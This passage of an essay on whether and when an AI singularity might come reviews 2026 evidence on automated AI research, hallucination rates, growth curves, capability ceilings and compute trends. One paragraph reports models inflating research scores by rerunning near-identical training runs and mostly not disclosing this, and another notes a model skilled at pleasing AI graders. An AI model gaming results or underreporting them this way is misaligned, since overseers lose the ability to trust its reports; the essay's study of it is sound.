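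Epoch AI has also tested whether models can make a discovery in AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 processor-hours to invent a better method for the later stages of training. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention by which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on it. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training considerably. Counting only improvements within the rules of the test, and comparing at equal running time, Sol achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

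The models fell short partly because they chose poor ideas, but they also had trouble carrying out a known one. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently memorized the human method from their training data, and neither matched its score. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. Their results are early and cover only one invention.

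A direct test of research taste provides some evidence against delay. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra set a record on the TasteVal benchmark, above the existing trend, and doubts that taste will limit recursive self-improvement. He concedes that TasteVal may actually measure experimental design and that the model may have seen some of the answers. The record is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's finding, which came from complete pieces of work.

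### Reliability and knowing what one does not know

A researcher who is unsure of a fact can look it up or ask somebody, but language models often give a confident answer instead. The way developers train and test them encourages this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model trained to score well on it learns to guess, because even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average.

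The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this habit with questions on a broad range of topics. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. The model mostly declines to answer the rest. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Its October results, published in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, include much lower rates for two Google models. The last column of the table shows what each rate would mean for a model that knew the answers to 60 out of 100 questions.

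| Model | Month | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% | 2 |

The highest rate is about fifteen times the lowest. All five are large language models, so the technology does not make frequent guessing unavoidable, and developers can apparently reduce it a great deal. A low rate does not by itself make a model more useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses often, but Artificial Analysis also found that only Fable 5.2 answers more factual questions correctly.

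A model with a search engine can check many facts, but it has more trouble recognizing and admitting that its own research has failed. When tested on inventing a training method, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their reasoning records show they recognized that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person has to check every result, which may become the slow part of the work.

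The errors can also be in taste. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model researched 35 major works and built a website that Mollick thinks would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but noticed none of them itself. Mollick calls the result "jagged AGI" because simple mistakes and invented facts are no longer the main weakness, and the remaining gaps are harder to describe.

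Imperfect reliability hurts long projects most. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes another test by Artificial Analysis, in which models work on multi-week office projects with thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

That score may not mean a long delay, because all-or-nothing scores can rise suddenly, just as small gains in reliability per step greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish. A near-zero score may be one improvement away from a high one if training can reduce the remaining errors.

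### Physical and social work

Arithmetic and chess are difficult for people, but they have long been easier to automate than seeing, grasping and walking. The usual explanation for this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, is that natural selection has refined movement and perception for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain's methods for them are very efficient and hard to match. Formal reasoning is much more recent. Erdil infers that AI should automate scientific reasoning before physical skills, although many economists have treated scientific work as relatively safe from automation.

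AI models still fall short in physical work, but they are getting better at planning it. Artificial Analysis has a trial benchmark that tests whether language models grasp physical situations and can plan and carry out suitable actions in them. Fable 5.2 scored 75 on it, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79. The best models can already do most of the benchmark's basic tasks, so the firm is adding harder ones. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on Ember-0, another robotics benchmark, about twice the previous record. Replacing electricians would also require large numbers of reliable robots.

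There is much less evidence on work that depends on dealing with people, such as negotiating, selling or managing. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of human attention a month. The model compared 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about public building projects before bidding opened. For the first issues, it read the agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick thought the plan was as good as a strong student team's. He stopped the experiment before the model dealt with any customers, partly because he worried it would take their money and deliver something poor, so the work that involved other people was not tested.

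How much these gaps matter depends on which event is being forecast. Mollick's definition of AGI covers only intellectual work on a computer, which leaves out most of what many jobs involve. Superintelligence in essentially every field would require social skill and arguably physical skill. Automated AI research needs relatively little of either, at least until it depends on new chips and data centres.

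### Who expects delay and who expects failure

A missing ability can mean delay, if AI will acquire it later, or failure, if current methods can never provide it. Most prominent critics expect delay. Marcus rules out a singularity this decade but thinks superintelligence may well come some day. His main argument is that intelligence has many dimensions, and AI has advanced a long way on some but not on others. For the same reason, he doubts that people will look back on any single moment as the singularity. He also points to companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. Some executives attribute the rehiring to AI's limitations, but they also cite its cost, and firms hire for many other reasons, so the rehiring is only indirect evidence about AI's abilities.

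In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide AI progress into inventing methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. They expect the whole process to take decades, as it did with electricity. They argue that a model can pass a bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job, because exams favour knowledge of the subject over practical skills that are hard to test. They therefore forecast a delay in AI's effect on the economy. But they reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence, so their position on the singularity is closer to predicting that it won't happen than that it will come late.

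Erdil is harder to classify because he identifies a missing algorithm but argues in the same essay that AI will advance faster than most economists think. Elsewhere, he has argued that full automation is probably decades away. Anson Ho, another Epoch AI researcher, tried to automate his own tasks with AI before the group's larger study, and the AI failed all of them. He still expected AI to succeed on at least some of them by the end of the decade.

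Critics who expect delay often give a number of years without deriving it. *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, responds to the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who expected a superintelligent AGI within three to eight years. The post suggests 20 to 30 years for AGI, arguing that nobody knows all the elements that general intelligence requires. That uncertainty is a good reason to doubt Goertzel's date, but it cannot support a particular later one, because a missing element could be found next month or in thirty years.

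### Why present weaknesses may be a poor guide

The most general reply comes from the essay in which Erdil identified the missing algorithm. Erdil argues that extending past progress works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some degree, but badly for tasks it cannot do at all. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do did not mention answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics, all of which had become central by 2025. People who relied on the abilities of the time expected those abilities to improve and missed the new kinds.

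Erdil finds the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add only about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu started from the roughly 20% of work that language models could affect and assumed that automating 23% of that work would be profitable, which leaves 4.6% of all work. He also assumed modest savings on each task, so the total was small. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable forecast for slightly better language models. But the estimate leaves out the tasks that AI will learn to do during the decade, and Erdil expects most of the gains to come from those.

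For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil proposes estimating how much computation it would take to find the missing algorithm. AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations in total by early 2025, and physical limits mean that evolution cannot have used more than about 10^45. Erdil assumes that the amount required is equally likely to fall within any of the fifteen factors of ten between 10^30 and 10^45. If the developers' total grows a thousandfold by the end of the decade, it will cover three of those fifteen, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, then raises it by an unspecified amount because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

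This is a good argument against treating a present weakness as permanent, but it is poor support for a date around 2030. Before the final adjustment, the calculation leaves a 90% chance that the algorithm will still be missing by then. The result also depends heavily on the upper limit, which is only the most that evolution could have used. If the limit were 10^36, the same thousandfold growth would give a 50% chance of finding the algorithm before the adjustment.

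A more practical reply is that larger models and ordinary engineering are already closing the gaps. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI completes real freelance projects as well as a paid professional would. The best system did so on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5, with better scaffolding, later reached 15.8%. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate chart-making.

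The same pattern appears in harder tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of high-value work that includes chip design, law and AI self-improvement. The best model scored 12% at the start of November, and by the end of the month GPT-6.2 Astra had taken a substantial lead. It scored 37.6% on the part that tests safe and appropriate behaviour, four times the previous record. Much of that gain came from asking permission before acting and not leaking personal data, which looks more like better training than a new kind of intelligence.

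These improvements are strong evidence against assuming that today's failures will last. They are weaker evidence that models will improve at learning on the job and choosing research questions, because developers lack a quick and trustworthy score for training these skills. GPT-6.2 Astra shows how unevenly training can work. Mowshowitz finds that it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly.

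AI research may not require the missing abilities, and for a date around 2030 this is the most important reply to the case for delay. Much of the work is writing code and running experiments with measurable results, so an AI could make up for poor judgement about which ideas to try by trying more of them. Suppose that one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in fifty of an AI's. The AI then needs ten times as many experiments for each success. That is practical if an experiment takes an hour on one processor, but not if it takes a large share of a company's compute, and the results of small experiments do not always hold for large models. METR's tests of research judgement and the AI companies' own records are more direct evidence of how much judgement the work requires.

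If trial and error is enough, automated researchers could develop the abilities they lack, and the delay might be short. If it is not, people will still have to choose which expensive experiments to run and check the results, and an intelligence explosion cannot run much faster than people can do this work.

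## The case that growth will level off without a singularity

People who expect AI to level off can argue from how growth usually works, without naming an ability that AI lacks. Bacteria in a dish and railway networks both grow by a steady percentage for a while, then slow down as they run out of food or of places worth connecting. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, and nothing in a finite world grows that fast for long. If improvements also become harder to find, AI could overtake people at most tasks while progress stays slow enough to follow. People who hold this view don't expect a technological singularity or an intelligence explosion, but they can still expect AGI and even superintelligence.

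### Why a levelling curve is hard to spot

The simplest equation for growth that levels off is the logistic equation:

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K)

A is again some measure of capability, g is the starting growth rate and K is the ceiling. While A is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The curve is S-shaped and steepest at its inflection point, where A is half of K. If A starts at 1, the solution is K/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−gt)). The table compares this solution, for K = 1,000, with an exponential.

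| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |

A growth curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and one with a ceiling of a million are only 6% apart after six doublings. METR's time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a forecaster with six doublings of such data could not tell which ceiling applied.

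Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025. A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, and the best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of roughly two hours, so this curve levels off at a few hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper came out. Even the bottom of METR's confidence interval for that estimate, 5.3 hours, is probably above the curve's limit.

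Their second model has held up better. It multiplies two logistic curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the reasoning that developers began to train in 2024. The first has its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several evenly spaced logistic curves keeps growing rapidly until the last one starts to flatten. On this account, the exponential trend comes from a series of separate breakthroughs and will end when they stop arriving. Todd, who lists four drivers of progress, gives much the same history but expects a fifth driver.

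The data since July do not test the second model well, because by September the best AI models had passed the longest horizon that METR's original tasks could measure. In November, METR found that research-related capabilities were improving rapidly, which counts against a plateau. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and offer their curve as an alternative.

### The population singularity of 13 November 2026

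The best-known date for a mathematical singularity came from data about people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, which gives a logistic curve and works well for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and colleagues, who worked in an electrical engineering department, reasoned that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster per head. Their fitted formula for the population N in year t was:

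N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero in late 2026, which makes N infinite. The formula's typical error over two thousand years of data was about 7%, and the predicted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. Mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), said the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

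The day passed with a little over eight billion people alive. On a hyperbola like this one, each doubling takes about half the time left before the singularity. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the formula the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. When the population reached eight billion in November 2022, the formula gave 45 billion.

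Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children. The global birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that a stable population would require a cut of about that size, to a little over two children per family, but they thought it would take a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat". Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster never expected the singularity and wanted to show that some limit would prevent it. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% probability that the population will peak this century.

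The timing of the failure matters for AI forecasts. Population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in 1963 (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*), three years after the paper appeared. Yet the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Growth in the 1960s was faster than the formula required, so the actual population moved ahead of the projection, and it took decades of slower growth to erase that lead. By 1993 the formula required growth of 2.9% a year, higher than the world had ever reached. The total therefore looked right for thirty years after the growth rate had started to fall. A forecaster who checks only whether AI has reached the predicted level could miss a slowdown in the same way.

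A stable forecast date is also weak evidence that the forecast is right. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The estimates had been converging on one date for a thousand years, but nothing happened on that date.

The economist Michael Kremer later gave a reason why a hyperbola fitted for so long. In his 1993 model, more people have more ideas, and better technology can feed more people. If population is proportional to the level of technology A, and each person adds to its percentage growth, then A grows at a rate proportional to A², which is the growth equation with r = 2. The loop broke when richer societies stopped having larger families, so new technology no longer led to more inventors. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could close the loop again by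 turning money into researchers. This is a good reply to treating population as a direct precedent, because a company that can copy its researchers does not depend on parents' decisions about family size. However, it must still be able to pay for the chips that run the copies.

### Curves through the history of technology

Kurzweil listed milestones from the origin of life to the computer, showed that the gaps between them had shrunk, and set the Singularity at 2045. The historian Andrey Korotayev later fitted hyperbolas to such lists. The curve for Kurzweil's list became infinite in about 2029, and the curve for a list by the physicist Alexander Panov did so in about 2027. Turchin counted fits of this kind as evidence for dangerous AI before 2030, but the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette got 2052, give or take ten years, from population and economic data. In a passage that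 Kendiukhov quotes, Johansen and Sornette treat such a date as the sign of an abrupt change of regime, which could be a slowdown as easily as an explosion.

The lists are biased towards recent events, which are known in more detail. People tend to pick about as many milestones from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before that, so the gaps between milestones shrink towards the author's own time, whatever the true pace of change. A scholar who made a list in the same way in 1500 would have predicted a singularity in the sixteenth century.

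Similar data can also fit a logistic curve, or S-curve. Theodore Modis fitted one to 28 historical milestones, and Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, describe AI development as a series of logistic waves. They fit the sum of three logistic curves to the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The midpoints fall in 1957, 1993 and mid-2024. The third wave, deep learning, is the largest, with a ceiling of about 1,665 systems compared with 63 for the second. In their fit, this wave runs from 2009 to 2040. AI development should have been fastest around 2024 and should fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a theoretical breakthrough starts a fourth wave. A separate fit to the number of AI papers published online from 2008 to 2023 also gives a midpoint in late 2024. Jin and colleagues conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable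 future.

Their sum of curves fits the count of systems much better than an exponential, explaining 99.96% of the variation against 94.5%, but it has ten adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier. A more serious problem is that the log-periodic power law, which they also tested, fits almost as well, explaining 99.95%. Physicists use this formula for processes that accelerate towards a critical date, such as a market bubble before a crash. The data therefore fit a fading wave and an approaching singularity almost equally well. The supposed peak in mid-2024 also comes after the last data point, and the logistic table shows that a ceiling is hard to estimate in that case.

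The events of 2026 do not refute the forecast for the number of systems. On the fitted curve, new systems would still appear at 92% of the peak rate at the end of 2026, and the rate would not halve until 2032. But the study counts systems and papers and does not measure what AI can do. Progress in capability did not peak in 2024, judging by the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic in 2026. Paper counts are also becoming a worse measure of human effort. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by one internal model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error.

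### Reasons to expect a ceiling

The curves cannot show whether growth will level off, so the case depends on reasons to think that growth in intelligence must slow. The computer scientist Toby Walsh collected six such reasons in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and denied only that runaway growth in its intelligence would follow.

Walsh argues that speed alone does not produce intelligence, because a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Walsh also argues that human intelligence is one point on a wide spectrum, so it is unclear why passing it should set off an intelligence explosion. Supporters of the singularity answer that humans are the first creatures able to design AI. Walsh replies that this assumes we are clever enough to build a machine that can start the process, which is the point in dispute.

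Another argument, which Walsh rated among the strongest, is that a system can be good at a task without being good at improving itself. By 2016 deep learning had transformed speech recognition, but people had made all the improvements to deep learning itself. The argument is much weaker now, because models write code and run experiments for the companies that train their successors.

Walsh's point about diminishing returns holds up better. A system might improve itself forever and still stay below a fixed level. If the first redesign adds half of the original intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., which never exceeds 2. The limit could be barely above the starting point or far above it, depending on how quickly the gains shrink. If each gain is 90% of the last, the total approaches 6, and if it is 99%, the total approaches 51.

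The first of the remaining two arguments is that intelligence may have a ceiling that emerges from its complexity, just as people seem able to maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. The second is that some problems are beyond any computer, and others get harder too quickly for even an exponentially improving machine to keep up. People face these mathematical limits too, so the limits restrict how far AI can go but don't prevent it from overtaking us.

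The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case against explosive growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), which disputes the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad says that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and gives four reasons to expect slower growth.

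The best-supported argument is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The closest case to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or by half about every ten years. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would not escape this decline, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

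But chips kept improving throughout those four decades because the industry kept increasing its research effort. Falling productivity slows progress only when effort stops growing fast enough to compensate. If AI can do research, effort could grow much faster than it ever did with people. Growth would then level off only if each improvement in AI supplied less new effort than the next one required. Thorstad also concedes that falling productivity may not severely threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Its effect builds up over many rounds of improvement, and automated AI research, and perhaps superintelligence, might need only a few.

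Thorstad's second reason is that a single slow step can hold up the whole process. Nobody can build mines, factories and power stations thousands of times faster overnight. This is a convincing argument against infinite speed, but even a tenfold speed-up would compress ten years of progress into one, which many people would struggle to follow. The third reason, physical limits, has a similar scope. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, which restricts how much further they can shrink but not how many a company can buy.

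The last reason is that exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But as Ord's chess example shows, linear gains on one scale can be exponential on another. Thorstad invited opponents to supply a measure that grows exponentially, and said that nobody had offered a plausible one. METR's time horizons, published the following year, meet that request if task length is a fair measure of intelligence.

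The philosopher David Chalmers argued that greater intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines, and pointed to how much more Alan Turing achieved than an average person would have. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. His objection also applies to the newest evidence, METR's estimate for Anthropic. That estimate is much better evidence than an anecdote about Turing, but it is still only one point on the curve, so it cannot establish that the acceleration will last through many rounds of improvement.

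### How soon an observer could tell

Li and colleagues calculate how much evidence it would take to distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. In their model, AI improves through separate ideas that arrive at random times, and each idea raises capability by a fixed percentage. Under steady growth, the average wait between ideas stays the same. Under acceleration, each idea shortens the average wait for the next. The observer watches n ideas arrive and then decides once which process is at work. The number of ideas needed is approximately:

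n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here ℓ is the amount by which each idea raises the logarithm of the rate at which ideas arrive, and z depends on how often the observer may be wrong. For a 5% risk of error in either direction, z is 1.645 and the formula becomes 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3). If ℓ is one-eighth as large, the observer needs four times as many ideas.

How much warning this gives depends on how much each idea improves AI. In an illustrative case from Li and colleagues, capability starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months and the exponent r in the growth equation is 1.39. If each idea improves AI by 1%, the observer needs about 130 ideas, after which roughly 60% of the expected time to the explosion, or ten months, is left. If each idea doubles capability, the formula gives about eight ideas. After nine, only 9% of the expected time is left, or less than two months.

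A real observer would do worse than the one in the model, who sees every useful idea as it arrives and knows in advance both the normal rate and how strong the acceleration would be. Outsiders see product releases and papers, some of which turn out to be wrong. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that not knowing the normal rate would raise the number of ideas needed to detect the acceleration by about 60%. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number would be enough. They present this as a result about detection, not a forecast. It weakens arguments on both sides, because neither a few years of smooth exponential growth nor a few fast months are enough to tell whether an explosion will happen.

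### How high the ceiling would have to be

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that growth will stop at some point. Genewein and colleagues write that friction usually bends such growth into an S-curve long before any mathematical singularity, but that nobody knows where the slowdown will begin for automated AI research. Kendiukhov considers the physical limits so high that a model can ignore them for now. Walsh expects limits to matter, but sees no reason why they must lie either close to human intelligence or far above it.

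The exact height of a ceiling on capability makes little difference to when a forecast reaches a threshold, unless the ceiling is close to the threshold. Suppose that superintelligence requires 100 times today's capability on some scale, and that capability now doubles every four months. Exponential growth would reach that level in 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years. The table shows how much longer logistic growth would take.

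| Ceiling, as a multiple of today's capability | Doubling times needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.8 | Under three weeks |
| 200 | 7.6 | 4 months |
| 110 | 10.1 | 14 months |
| 101 | 13.3 | 27 months |
| Below 100 | Never reached | Permanent |

A ceiling on AI capability would prevent superintelligence if it were just below the threshold for it, and would hardly affect the date if it were ten times as high as the threshold. Only a ceiling within a narrow range above the threshold would delay superintelligence by a year or more without preventing it. Growth could therefore follow an S-curve, as this view predicts, and still reach automated research and superintelligence before it slows.

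Levelling off prevents a singularity only if the ceiling is low, and most arguments for a ceiling include no estimate of its height. There is little reason to expect a ceiling at the human level. The human brain is limited by the size of the skull and a power supply of about 20 watts, and chess programs kept improving long after they beat the world champion. A low ceiling is more likely to come from what developers can afford to build than from a limit on intelligence itself.

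## Whether computing power, money, electricity and data can keep growing

How far AI gets before growth levels off depends partly on how long developers can keep buying more chips, electricity and data. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report for Google DeepMind, extrapolates these trends and finds no compelling reason for them to stop before 2030. On that projection, the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest of 2025. A training run of that size would need about 10 gigawatts of power, which only the largest power plants produce, and chips worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

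### The newest growth rates

Most figures in this table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. The two data centre figures come from its *AI data centers*.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of leading training runs, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |
| Cost of those runs | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
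| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 20 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre, since 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre, since 2024 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |

Growth has been at least as fast as the 2025 report projected. The report projected that training compute would grow four- to fivefold a year, the cost of a leading training run two- to threefold, and the power it draws 2.1-fold.

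The growth rate of training compute is uncertain because developers disclose little about their newest models. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold a year, and the largest training run it lists is Grok 4's, which xAI released in July 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, it did so by concentrating on the later stages of training a smaller model. The fivefold trend therefore describes 2020 to 2025 better than it describes 2026.

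The evidence on chip sales is firmer, since much of it comes from company accounts. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI finds some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

Training compute has grown about twice as fast as chip sales, partly because developers have trained models for longer. Training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to stop lengthening around 2027, when they reach about nine months. Beyond that length, developers would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. Once runs stop lengthening, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold.

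Single training runs have also taken up a growing share of the world's AI chips. In 2025, a leading run used about 2.5% of them while it lasted. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in a little over five years.

### How effective compute is calculated

Effective compute combines the growth of physical compute with the gain from better methods:

effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency gain

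If physical compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it increases 256- to 625-fold in four years. If efficiency improves threefold a year, it increases 81-fold over the same period. The table multiplies these increases, then shows how much growth would remain if spending stopped rising.

| Scenario | Physical compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Effective compute after four years |
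|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast trend | 5 | 3 | 15 | 51,000-fold |
| Slower trend | 4 | 3 | 12 | 21,000-fold |
| Flat spending | 1.49 | 3 | 4.5 | 400-fold |
| Flat spending, smaller efficiency gains | 1.49 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 25-fold |

Physical compute is growing about fivefold a year, mostly because budgets are growing. Spending rises 3.5-fold a year and compute per dollar 1.49-fold, which together give growth of about 5.2-fold. If spending stayed flat, fivefold growth would take about four years.

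If spending stayed flat, progress would slow but not stop. Test scores have tended to rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in compute, so progress can be estimated by comparing the logarithms of these totals. A 400-fold increase would then bring about 55% as much progress as a 51,000-fold one, and a 25-fold increase about 30%. The world's stock of AI chips would also keep growing, because new purchases add to old ones. If sales have grown 2.5-fold a year and spending then freezes, the stock still grows about eightfold in four years, provided nobody scraps the old chips.

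The efficiency gain is the least certain number in this calculation. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates it from the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, which falls five- to tenfold a year. Looking only at open models, to control for competition, and then dividing out the fall in hardware prices leaves a gain of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two other estimates, and all three imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months.

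Other estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year when the later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* concerns the compute needed to match a level that an earlier model has already reached, which may fall faster than the compute needed to reach a new level. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, Ho's interval implies between 4,000 and 1.6 billion times as much effective compute after four years.

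Ho also questions whether efficiency grows independently of physical compute, which it must for the multiplication to hold. One set of experiments compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 operations of training and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as many. If this trend is extended to 10^23 operations, far beyond what the experiments covered, the advantage exceeds 20,000-fold. Much of the measured gain may therefore come from applying a few good ideas at larger scale, and that part would shrink if compute grew more slowly. With flat spending, the result could then be closer to 25-fold than to 400-fold. Ho's other explanation is better training data, whose benefits should depend less on compute.

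### Chips and electricity

For a few more years, the leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply of chips grows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing capacity was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% share, and that share grows by a third each year, it will reach about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five.

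After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. Fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its investment every year, even with better chips. Investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Even doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, which is plausible only if AI has greatly accelerated economic growth by then.

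Even with enough money, AI companies may not be able to buy enough chips. As 80,000 Hours explains, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, which already take up about half of its most advanced capacity. Once they take up all of it, further growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Even at maximum output, ASML might be able to support growth of only 20% a year in world chip production from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, compute for AI would grow by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56).

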